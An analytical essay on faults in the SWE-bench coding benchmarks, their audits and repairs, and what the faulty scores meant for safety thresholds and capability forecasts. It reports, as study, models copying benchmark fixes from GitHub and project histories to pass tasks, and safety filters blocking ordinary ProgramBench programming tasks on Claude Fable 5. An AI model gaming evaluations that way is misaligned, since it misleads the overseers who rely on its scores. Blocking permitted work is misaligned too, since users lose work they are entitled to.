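- **Underspecified prompts** correspond to the earlier wide tests. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the paper on Scale AI's later repair of the benchmark, describe such a case in a security scanner called vuls. When the scanner can't read an application's name, it should fall back on the name of the application's folder. Two agents reported `Sample.app`, but the test expects `Sample`.
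- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. Another flipt task asks for a way to store and retrieve data, but a patch passes even if its storage function does nothing.
- **Misleading prompts** point a model toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests. In a task from Open Library, the instructions ask for one space and the hidden test expects two, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

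The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. This figure measures whether they found the same kind of fault, not whether they agreed that a task was broken. The engineers also chose several categories for one task more often than the agents did, which makes overlap more likely.

The engineers and the agents disagreed most about weak tests. For 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), the engineers' most common label was low coverage, compared with 4.1% (30 tasks) for the agents. This difference of about 39 tasks accounts for most of the 49-task gap between their totals. The pipeline relied partly on records of failed attempts, which rarely reveal weak tests. The filter may have missed other tasks with weak tests for the same reason, and the random sample of 100 tasks in February suggests that they were common.

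### Comparing the two OpenAI audits

The 59.4% from February is a share of the tasks that o3 had trouble solving, while the 30% from July is a share of Pro's whole public set, so the lower July figure doesn't mean that Pro was the better benchmark.

| | SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | SWE-bench Pro, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 286 that the automatic filter flagged |
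| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task, then a second team | Agents and a researcher; separately, five engineers per task |
| Faults counted | Mainly narrow and wide tests | The same, plus weak tests and misleading prompts |
| Broken tasks | 82 | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% or 87.1% |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

Pro looks worse in the last row, which is the fairest comparison. Part of the difference comes from counting weak tests, which the February audit did not look for. Without the low-coverage tasks, Pro has about 170 broken tasks by the agents' count and 180 by the engineers', or 23% to 25%, which is still well above 16.4%.

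The selection methods also differed, so a study that applied one method to both benchmarks is better evidence. Aggarwal and Hu had their two AI judges check every public Pro task and every Verified task. The judges flagged 35% of Pro tasks for tests that require unstated details, compared with 23% of Verified tasks. The most severe cases made up 16% of Pro and 8% of Verified.

The result for Pro could be too low, because the judges missed 10 of the 45 Pro tasks that other researchers had identified as unfair. Pro's descriptions are longer and specify more names and messages, so the judges accepted more of what the tests require. On the other hand, Aggarwal and Hu could measure false alarms only on Verified. Still, both comparisons suggest that unfair tests were roughly one and a half times as common in Pro, even though Scale AI's writers had added requirements to prevent them.

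### How could a model score 80.3%?

If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves all the others should score about 70%. The best score OpenAI mentioned was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. OpenAI's two counts leave 531 sound tasks (agents) or 482 (engineers), so the model must have passed at least 56 or 105 broken ones.

Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, because they accept incomplete fixes, which raises scores. Only unfair tests and misleading prompts lower the ceiling. If tasks with low-coverage tests count as passable, the ceiling rises to about 77% by the agents' count and 75% by the engineers'. A score of 80.3% is still 26 to 36 tasks above those ceilings.

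The model could have guessed the missing details, remembered the fix or found it online. OpenAI had already argued in its February announcement that models do better on underspecified tasks they have seen in training. Looking up answers can also raise scores substantially. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them. Whether looking up answers affected the 80.3% depends on how Anthropic set up its test.

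Nobody can correct a Pro score by adding or subtracting 30 points. Datacurve's average correction doesn't work for the strongest models either. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 19.7% of the tasks, so the tests cannot have wrongly rejected its work on 24% of all tasks.

### How well AI models find such flaws

OpenAI argued that flaws had become easier to detect because models could now inspect tests, patches and records of attempts in detail. Its own results only partly support this, because the agents found many broken tasks but fewer than the engineers did.

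AI reviewers also raise false alarms. When AI audits flagged 200 Pro tasks during Scale AI's repair, engineers rejected the complaints about 45. Most of the rejected complaints were that the instructions gave away the solution. A model may also flag a broken task for the wrong reason. Aggarwal and Hu cite Task Verification Bench, a test of AI auditors which showed that counting every flagged task as a success can overstate the detection rate for known defects by up to 54 percentage points.

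One safeguard is to require evidence that anyone can check by running the tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* used Claude and GPT models to look for unfair tests in 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym. To call a task's tests unfair, a model had to write an alternative fix and show that the tests rejected it. Where the models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed and debated each other's fixes, which cleared 171 of 374 tasks. Both model families judged 963 tasks unfair, and only one family judged another 128 unfair. Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative fix, but someone still has to decide whether that fix is correct.

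Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to auditing benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that five models can audit 50 complex tasks for under $15. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, its system found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors later confirmed. On another benchmark, it exactly matched 83.3% of the corrections experts had made independently. But the paper says experts still need to review the findings, and it leaves benchmarks like SWE-bench to future work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to 168 benchmarks, using an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 to check each task's instructions, environment and grading.

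### Did OpenAI act because Grok 4.5 had overtaken it?

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) appeared on July 8, the same day as OpenAI's audit. SpaceXAI reported a Pro score of 64.7% for Grok 4.5 and listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%, a difference of about 45 tasks.

Three days later, Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), whose title begins "Double standards?!", reported that internet users doubted OpenAI's motives, complaining that it had used Pro to promote its models while it was winning and rejected Pro once a competitor scored higher.

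The dates and scores are right, but Grok 4.5 can't have prompted the audit. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and those 1,430 reviews must have begun well before July 8. OpenAI had also been behind for months. Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 64.3% in April, almost the same as Grok 4.5, and SpaceXAI's chart puts Anthropic's Fable at 80.4%. GPT-5.5 came last of the six models on that chart.

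A broader charge of self-interest is harder to dismiss. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the day after the audit, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, so it discredited a benchmark on which it was trailing just before an important launch. It could also see that its ranking might improve without Pro. In mid-June, the testing company Artificial Analysis had replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points, The Decoder reports, and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

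But Artificial Analysis made that change before OpenAI published anything, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI had also expressed doubts about Pro in April, while it was still publishing its own Pro scores. Ganhotra points out that the GPT-5.5 launch announcement marked the Pro score with a note about evidence of memorization. And if OpenAI had wanted only to look better, it could have recommended DeepSWE, where the first results put GPT-5.5 14 points ahead of the next model and 16 ahead of the best Claude model. Instead, it named no replacement and asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers.

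OpenAI may have chosen the publication date to suit itself, and its findings are hard to check because it did not publish its verdict on each task. But Scale AI's own review found many of the same problems, so the case against SWE-bench Pro no longer depends on OpenAI's word.

### Scale AI's repaired version

Scale AI and Reflection AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2 in October 2026. Some of the problems it corrects had long been public. A GitHub user had reported in 2025 that the fixes were visible in the projects' histories. A commenter on the LessWrong post audited the whole benchmark, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and reported this to its maintainers, but got no reply.

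For V2, an automated audit first flagged 387 of the 731 tasks, and engineers revised them. Two more AI audits flagged 200 tasks, some for faults that the first revision hadn't fixed. One of these audits examined failed attempts by strong agents and found 39 tasks that the other had missed. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the reported faults.

The engineers could correct a task's instructions, but they discarded the task if the fault was in its tests. To check each repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the revised instructions alone. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Neither the 2024 review nor OpenAI's audits had used this check.

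Scale AI discarded 89 tasks and made specific repairs to 391 of the 642 that remain in V2, so it removed or repaired 480, or 66% of the original set. That is not the share of tasks that were broken in OpenAI's sense, because in 247 cases the main change concerned the grading software or environment, and some of those changes only stopped the grader from running unnecessary tests.

The categories closest to OpenAI's give a more useful comparison. Dan and colleagues list 141 tasks with unstated requirements, 15 with instructions that contradict the tests and 34 with insufficient tests. These 190 tasks are 26% of the original set, close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agents. The match is approximate because the two teams used different standards and Scale AI counted each task under its main repair. But Scale AI had good reason to want a low number, so its result is stronger support for OpenAI's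 estimate.

Some of the grading faults caused correct patches to fail. The old grader could not install the hidden tests if an agent had edited one of the same files, even when the task required that edit. Claude Opus 5 and the open model GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 attempts this way. V2 restores those files before grading. It also removes the later project history, blocks internet access and grades each patch in a fresh copy of the environment.

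Scale AI also dropped an instruction telling agents not to edit tests. Datacurve had found that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran their own tests in only 28% and 18% of attempts on Pro, compared with more than 80% on DeepSWE, which has no such instruction. The instruction had probably discouraged the useful habit of writing and running tests.

Once the instructions were complete, models solved many tasks that had seemed too hard. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. No agent they tried had solved the old version of 18 of them, but all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. All five systems tested solved the vuls task once its instructions included the requirement to remove the `.app` ending.

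Another group of researchers made a repaired version called SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which is unrelated to SWE-bench Verified. They revised 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. When they also blocked access to answers, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 of its failures became passes.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of V2, or all but four tasks, and the next three systems score between 96.9% and 99.1%. Memorization may contribute to these scores, because the fixes are older than all the models tested and blocking the internet doesn't remove what models remember from training. Dan and colleagues say that small differences among the strongest systems no longer reflect differences in ability. V2 is still useful for comparing weaker and cheaper models, but the strongest models already had little room to improve on it when it came out.

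## What did the flaws mean for safety decisions and forecasts?

OpenAI built Verified for its Preparedness Framework, which ties the safeguards on a model to its measured capabilities. In 2024, the framework's risk categories included *model autonomy*, a model's ability to act without supervision, and OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for the "Medium" level of that risk. OpenAI warned that the benchmark covered only a small part of what Medium meant. Better scaffolds raised models' scores, and OpenAI concluded that it has to keep testing a model after training because outsiders can make a released model more capable.

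The role of Verified had shrunk by February 2026. Olivia Watkins told Latent Space that the framework then tracked biological risk, cybersecurity, and a third category combining research automation and model autonomy. Coding is a key part of that third category, but OpenAI now had to test whether models can automate research, and fixing small bugs is weak evidence of that ability. Still, OpenAI wrote in its announcement that tracking and forecasting coding progress remained an important part of the framework. In a July post, OpenAI warned that faulty evaluations can misrepresent *safety cases*, the arguments a developer makes that a model is safe to release. OpenAI did not identify in either post a decision that changed because of a faulty score.

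### Anthropic's cutoff

Anthropic published enough numbers to check how the flaws could have affected its safety decisions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections for more capable models and groups these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The policy includes an early "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of 2–8 hour software tasks without help. Anthropic aims to have met, or nearly met, the ASL-3 security standard by the time a model reaches this checkpoint.

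To test for this, Anthropic ran its models on the Verified tasks that reviewers had expected to take over an hour. The cutoff was an average pass rate above 50% over ten runs. Anthropic calls this a *rule-out* evaluation because a score below the cutoff shows that a model lacks the capability, while a score above it doesn't settle whether the model has it.

| Model | Date | Average solved | Share | Needed to exceed |
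|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 15.4 of 42 | 36.7% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.24 of 45 | 47.2% | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.7 of 45 | 48.2% | 22.5 |

The last three models fell 0.8 to 1.5 tasks short of the cutoff. With only 45 tasks, the standard error can be as large as 3.4 tasks, so such small gaps are weak evidence that the models' true performance was below it.

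Unfair tests weaken the results further. Aggarwal and Hu's AI judges flagged 26 of the 45 long tasks for having tests that demand unstated details. A model that solved only the other 19 would score 42% and stay below the cutoff.

The flagged tasks made the cutoff harder to reach than it looked, but not impossible. Models do pass some flagged tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro later passed all 45 tasks. The leading systems in Aggarwal and Hu's study passed 31% of flagged tasks of all lengths. At that rate, Opus 4.5 would have passed about eight of the 26 flagged tasks, and its other 13 passes would be 68% of the 19 sound ones. Its score on the sound tasks would have been below 50% only if it passed at least 12 flagged tasks. That is possible, because it was a stronger model than most of those systems and had memorized at least some material from the benchmark. Still, these results were poor grounds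 for saying that Opus 4.5 lacked the capability.

The practical damage was probably small. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 under the ASL-3 standard anyway, and had met all the checkpoint's requirements by the release of Opus 4.6. In May 2025, Anthropic also had a second checkpoint test, a METR task about removing near-duplicate lines from a file. Both Claude 4 models scored above its cutoff, so Anthropic no longer considered it valid for ruling anything out. Anthropic's later system cards list only the hard Verified tasks as a checkpoint test.

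Anthropic did not use Verified for its next threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model reaches when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Most of the automated tests for this threshold were too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five first said the model could already replace such a researcher or would be able to within three months. When Anthropic followed up, all five either had been using a different or easier standard or became more pessimistic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3 but wrote that "the system for that has broken down". He added that every other company's system was worse.

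So the hard Verified tasks were among the few automated autonomy evaluations on which the newest Claude models still fell short, possibly because the tasks' tests were unfair.

### Errors in opposite directions

When a company uses a low score to rule out a dangerous capability, a score that is too low is the more serious error, because a model that could do the work then gets weaker safeguards than it needs. Unfair tests cause this error. Memorization and weak tests that accept wrong fixes make a model look stronger than it is. This is safer because it probably leads to extra caution, but if a model passes the cutoff this way, the test can no longer rule out the capability and the company has to find other evidence.

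A benchmark score can match a model's real ability even when some tests are flawed and the model has memorized some answers. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have tests that demand an unstated detail. A model can write a correct fix for 70 of the 100 tasks, including 14 of those 20, but it never guesses the unstated details, so without memorization it passes only 56. Now suppose it saw some of the fixes in training. It remembers the missing detail for six of those 14 tasks, and it recites the fixes for eight fair tasks that were beyond it. Its score rises to 70, the same as the number of tasks it can fix correctly without memorization.

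| | 80 fair tasks | 20 unfair tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can solve by itself | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Passes with nothing memorized | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| Passes with some fixes memorized | 64 | 6 | 70 |

The score of 70% matches the model's skill by accident. The tests reject eight correct fixes, and eight recited ones take their place.

Correcting only one of the faults would make this score less accurate. The model would score 78% if the tests were repaired but the old tasks were kept, and 56% if the tasks were new but the tests were equally unfair. Scale AI's repaired version of SWE-bench Pro risks the first error because it kept the old fixes.

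The balance between skill and memorization also varies from one model to the next. If a successor had the same skill but remembered five more fixes, it would score 75%, and the developer could announce a five-point improvement.

The errors from unfair tests and memorization also may not cancel out on part of a benchmark. Long tasks have unfair tests more often than short ones, and a long fix is harder to reproduce in full from memory. Anthropic's hard subset therefore probably understated its models' skill by more than the full benchmark did. But it is uncertain how much memorization helps on long tasks, because Wu and colleagues had very few of them to compare.

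### METR's cross-check

Forecasters want a measure that keeps rising after models score near the maximum on a benchmark. METR uses the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, with success becoming less likely as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the horizon on METR's own software and research tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

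METR used Verified to check whether this trend depended on its choice of tasks. According to its summary, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the horizon on Verified also grew exponentially, but it doubled in under three months.

SWE-bench Verified supported METR's finding of exponential growth but not its rate, and the difference in rate greatly changes a forecast. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every three months grows 16-fold. Starting from one hour, the horizon would reach a working month of about 167 hours after 4.3 years at the slower rate and after 22 months at the faster one.

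The human times are one possible reason for the gap. For Verified, METR had only reviewers' estimates, not times from people who had done the tasks. If reviewers underestimated how long the easy tasks take, as the six-task check suggests, the horizons of early models that could solve only those tasks would be too short, and growth since then would look too fast. Increasing memorization would also make growth look too fast. Neither effect has been quantified, so the three-month figure is a weak basis for a forecast.

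### What would 93.9% be in hours?

In April 2026, people were tempted to convert Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% into a time horizon. One commenter described a method in an online discussion of the model's system card. He took the average steepness of METR's curves for recent models and used the times at which developers saved their code to estimate how long the Verified tasks had taken. This method matches each score to one horizon, which was 6 hours for Opus 4.6's 80.8% and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview's 93.9%.

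He had never published the method because scores on Verified level off somewhere below 100%, and nobody knew where. He wrote that without that number, the horizons "could really be anything".

A simple curve through his two results shows why. If *s* is a model's score and *c* is the highest score that the tests allow, both in percent, the curve is:

horizon in hours = 0.87 × (*s* / (*c* − *s*))^1.345

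When *c* is 100, the formula reproduces his 6 and 34 hours. The table shows what it gives for the same two scores when the ceiling is lower.

| Ceiling | Opus 4.6 (80.8%) | Mythos Preview (93.9%) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 hours | 34 hours | 6-fold |
| 97% | 8 hours | 86 hours | 11-fold |
| 95% | 9 hours | 340 hours | 38-fold |
| 94% | 10 hours | 8,700 hours | 870-fold |
| 83.6% (OpenAI's audit) | 80 hours | No answer | – |

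The problem comes from *c* − *s* in the formula, which is the room a model has left below the ceiling. Opus 4.6 was far enough below most of these ceilings that its horizon hardly moves. Mythos Preview has 6.1 points left under a ceiling of 100%, 1.1 points under 95% and 0.1 points, or half a task, under 94%. The numbers at the bottom of the table are absurd as forecasts, and nobody proposed them. They come from treating the last few failures as a measure of skill, when flawed tests may have caused most of them.

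Later models have scored up to 97%, so 94% and 95% were not the highest possible scores, but converting scores to time horizons is still unreliable. Even with the ceiling fixed at 100%, a change of one standard error (about five tasks) would lower Mythos Preview's horizon from 34 hours to 28 or raise it to 44. If memorization had supplied three percentage points of its score, the horizon would drop to 19 hours. Verified also has only three tasks that reviewers expected to take more than four hours, so a 34-hour horizon describes work that the benchmark hardly contains.

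Other people in the discussion also had doubts. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only 61 days earlier, and a 5.7-fold increase in that time means a doubling every 24 days, compared with every 4.3 months in METR's latest figures. One person pointed out that the method puts the 50% horizon at only about three times the 80% horizon (the length of task that a model completes four times in five), although the usual ratio is five or six. The same person made a rough estimate from SWE-bench Pro and got an 80% horizon of 2.5 to 4 hours for Mythos Preview, compared with 11 hours from the Verified method. That estimate has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because Pro also has faulty tests and memorized fixes.

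It is easy to read too much into even an accurate time horizon. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do roughly what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours, which is less than what an employee who knows the project could do in that time.

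## How is coding ability measured now?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. The results table on the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has two coding rows, and neither is a SWE-bench score. OpenAI had already left SWE-bench out of the coding table in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch post for a model it began releasing on September 3. In June, R&D World could still compile SWE-bench Verified and Pro scores from Anthropic's documents.

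| Model | Release | Coding benchmarks among the developer's results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE v1.1, FrontierCode 1.1, an internal test of database migrations, an index from Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0, FrontierSWE v2 |
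| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | November 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0 |

The last row comes from press reports of the launch and may be incomplete. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) describes FrontierCode as a test of "merge-ready changes to real codebases". Sol came within 0.5 points of Astra on FrontierCode at about a fifth of the cost, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026).

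FrontierCode is the closest thing to a shared standard among these launches, but which company leads can still depend on the benchmark. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 2.7 points on FrontierCode 2.0 but trails it by 3.2 points on FrontierSWE v2.

### New tasks instead of old fixes

DeepSWE, the benchmark that Datacurve released with its audit of SWE-bench Pro, avoids memorized fixes by using 113 new tasks written for 91 active open-source projects. The solutions were never submitted to those projects. Epoch AI explains that each task has hand-written tests that check what the program does, not how the code does it. The function-name test in `pylint-4551` would break that rule. Agents work without internet access, and each model attempts the whole set four times.

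GPT-6 Astra narrowly leads DeepSWE v1.1 in OpenAI's September table. The table below gives scores for it and three other models on DeepSWE v1.1 and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks for agents.

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 37.3% |

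One DeepSWE task is worth 0.9 points, so less than two tasks separate the four models. On Terminal-Bench they are almost 39 points apart. The models may be equally good at the kind of work in DeepSWE. But Verified scores also bunched together near 80%, partly because of faulty tests, so the remaining quarter of DeepSWE is worth checking for the same problem.

Kim (2026), an outsider, had already checked the benchmark's reference solutions in *Auditing DeepSWE*. Kim first applied each task's solution and ran the tests on it, which needed no AI model, took less than an hour and cost under a dollar. At first, all 113 solutions failed. Kim suspected the setup, found that a piece of software was missing, and ran everything again. This time four solutions failed, and failed again when Kim ran each one alone.

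The cause could be a faulty task, a test that gives inconsistent results, or a change in the software environment since Datacurve built it, and Kim did not try to determine which. Four tasks are 3.5% of the benchmark, far too few to explain why the best models fail a quarter of it. Kim also tested the version from May, not the v1.1 that OpenAI used. In any case, a passing reference solution shows only that the tests accept one correct answer. Every task in SWE-bench Verified, including the unfair ones, had a reference solution that passed.

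Kim also checked DeepSWE's claim that its tasks are original, but for only one task. The function that task asks for did not appear in the project's code, pull requests or issues.

### Private company code

Specific Labs instead licensed code that was never public. Its *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from the codebases of working companies. In one, a billing service is sending invoices without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt everywhere. If the tax service rejects an address, the program has to report it and still issue the invoice. The instructions describe these rules in business terms, and the agent has to find the code that handles them.

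Each of eight models attempted every task eight times in a coding agent, usually one made by the model's developer. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 31 successes in 80 attempts (38.8%), followed by GPT-6 Astra with 27 (33.8%).

Ten tasks are too few to rank models this close together. Repeating a task shows how consistent a model is, but it doesn't enlarge the sample of tasks. The standard error of Fable 5.1's score could be as high as 15 points, and a model that passed one more task on every attempt would gain 10 points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2%, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's result, although the two are 1.4 points apart on DeepSWE. DeepSWE may be missing an important difference between them, but two tasks could also explain the gap. It amounts to 14 successful attempts, and two tasks account for 16 attempts.

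Specific Labs allows tests to require only behavior that the instructions state or that an agent could reasonably discover. OpenAI's reviewers applied a similar standard in 2024 and still let unfair tests through. Without access to the companies' code, outsiders can't check whether Specific Labs did better.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

FrontierCode, like METR's study of SWE-bench patches, is meant to measure whether maintainers would accept the code. Its maker, Cognition, sells the coding agent Devin. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) explains that more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spent over 40 hours on each task, and wrote the grading criteria. A solution that fails any *blocking* criterion gets zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

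Claude Opus 5.5 led the first results in October with 45.5%. This is an average mark, not the share of tasks solved, so it isn't comparable with a Verified score.

Cognition reviewed the developers' original fixes rather than assuming they were correct. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project accepted, often because reviewers had found a flaw in the accepted one. Through an automated check, Cognition also found a security hole in a project's real code and reported it to the maintainer. Reviewing the fixes addresses a weakness of both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which took their reference solutions from the projects' histories, including the mistakes.

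FrontierCode grades models even on things the instructions leave out. If a task describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighboring part, a good solution fixes both. Cognition also expects agents to reuse existing code, follow a project's conventions and write useful tests without being told. It contrasts this with a Terminal-Bench task that asks for a faster version of a Python library. The instructions for that task list the kinds of input the hidden tests cover and the required speed, 5,000 times that of the original. This makes the task very fair but leaves the model little to work out about what the user wants.

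OpenAI criticized Verified for unstated requirements, and the same objection could apply here. The defense is that a careful programmer can infer that a bug needs fixing everywhere, but can't infer an arbitrary function name. That distinction is sensible in clear cases, but in less clear ones it depends on the judgment of the person who wrote the criteria, and maintainers' judgments differ. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had accepted.

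In *SWE Atlas*, Scale AI researchers Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between working code and good code. They included 70 refactoring tasks, in which an agent has to reorganize code without changing what it does. Every model would pass 60% to 80% of these tasks if judged by tests alone. But the researchers also had an AI judge apply a checklist written by experts, with items such as whether the agent had removed code that was no longer needed. When both the tests and the checklist counted, the highest pass rate was 38.6%, with every model using the same simple scaffold. Unlike a test, though, an AI judge can make mistakes that are hard to reproduce.

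Cognition has an interest in the results because it also trains models, including SWE-2, which it launched in September, as reported in Four Signals' *Cognition launches new SWE-2 model, Rivaling Fable 5.1 and GPT-Astra* (2026). But among the eight models Cognition compared, SWE-2 fell from third place on FrontierCode 1.1 to sixth on the new version, 2.0, and its score dropped from 50.0% to 23.9%. The benchmark could still be biased in a subtler way, since it measures the kind of work Cognition designs Devin to do.

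### The same model at different settings

Fable 5.2's score on FrontierCode 2.0 depends on the effort setting the tester chooses. Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2*, compares two settings from Anthropic's system card. The model scored 49.1% at xhigh, the second-highest setting, and 45.7% at the highest, while the average cost per task rose from $14.19 to $44.70. Anthropic's table uses the xhigh score. With the score from the highest setting, Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 would have been 0.2 points instead of 3.6.

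Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 at the lower "high" setting nearly matched Opus 5.5's score for $6.72 per task, about half of what Opus 5.5 cost at its maximum. Yet Fable 5.2's price per token is twice that of Opus 5.5. A buyer who compared only token prices, or only the best scores, would miss this saving.

Anthropic labels the effort settings in its table, and Gemini 4 Carbon's 41.1% came from the medium setting. Readers can see that the comparison with Google's model is uneven, but not how it would have scored with more effort.

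When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 1.1, it told the model to reuse suitable code, follow established conventions and avoid needless test files, with the goal of "clean, mergeable code". Cognition wants agents to infer some of these preferences without being told. OpenAI says that the prompt resembles the one in its Codex product and that it did not optimize it for the benchmark. The score is therefore realistic for Codex users, but it is weaker evidence that Astra would follow these preferences without being asked. OpenAI attaches its note about the prompt only to Astra's scores, so part of Astra's 5.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's main set may come from the prompt.

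### Rebuilding a program from the outside

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, avoids errors in written task descriptions by not using them. Instead, an agent gets a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. The agent has up to six hours and no internet access.

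If the documentation is unclear, the agent can run the original program to see what it does. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* reports that four leading agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions on such experiments. The tests run the finished program from the outside, so they don't need to depend on a particular function name or internal structure. Testing this way is probably the cleanest solution to overly narrow tests, but it works only for programs that someone can fully describe by their behavior.

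The tests still need checking because an AI agent wrote them. Vetto audited the published set and then built 50 new tasks with stricter controls against duplicate tests, information leaks, ways to cheat and unfair demands. Duplicates matter because the benchmark also gives partial credit for the share of tests passed, so ten versions of one easy test would count ten times. Vetto has several AI models write tests independently and then removes the overlap.

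Anthropic reported scores of 84% to 93% for Claude Mythos 5 and 79% to 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. Scores this high probably reflect partial credit, because ProgramBench counts a task as solved only if every test passes, which is a much harder standard for a program the size of SQLite.

Memorization remains a weakness, since all the programs are open source. Vetto accepts that models may have seen the code in training, but argues that they may still be unable to retrieve it when starting from a program's behavior. It compares this to the *reversal curse*, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions about B. The analogy is reasonable, but the cases differ because an agent that reads SQLite's documentation knows exactly which program it is rebuilding. Vetto also recommends training models on such tasks, which may improve them at the benchmark faster than at other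 programming.

Anthropic's safety filters block these tasks on Claude Fable 5, the version of the model for general use. When outside testers ran ProgramBench on it, another model took over in every run, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. The published score for Mythos 5 therefore measures an ability that most Anthropic customers could not use.

### Tests that only the developer can see

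A company can also avoid leaks by writing its own benchmark and keeping it private. OpenAI did this with Expert-SWE and reported scores of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and disclosed nothing about the benchmark's contents or how it was checked.

Nobody can tell whether the 4.6-point gain is larger than chance would produce without knowing how many tasks the test included. If OpenAI had tested the two models on separate samples, it would have needed about 750 tasks in each to show a convincing difference. Fewer would be enough if both models did the same tasks, but 50 or 100 would probably be too few.

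OpenAI's internal test of database migrations for GPT-6 Astra is slightly more informative because it includes two other models. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.7%. But OpenAI chose the tasks and keeps them secret. Other companies also use their own secret tasks. Ganhotra mentions an internal coding evaluation in Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7, and CursorBench, from the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

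A company knows the tasks in its internal tests, so it can use them to tell whether a new model is better than the last one. Anthropic relied partly on such tests when it concluded that memorization did not explain Mythos Preview's gains. Internal test scores are much weaker evidence in a launch announcement, where the company also chooses which results to show.

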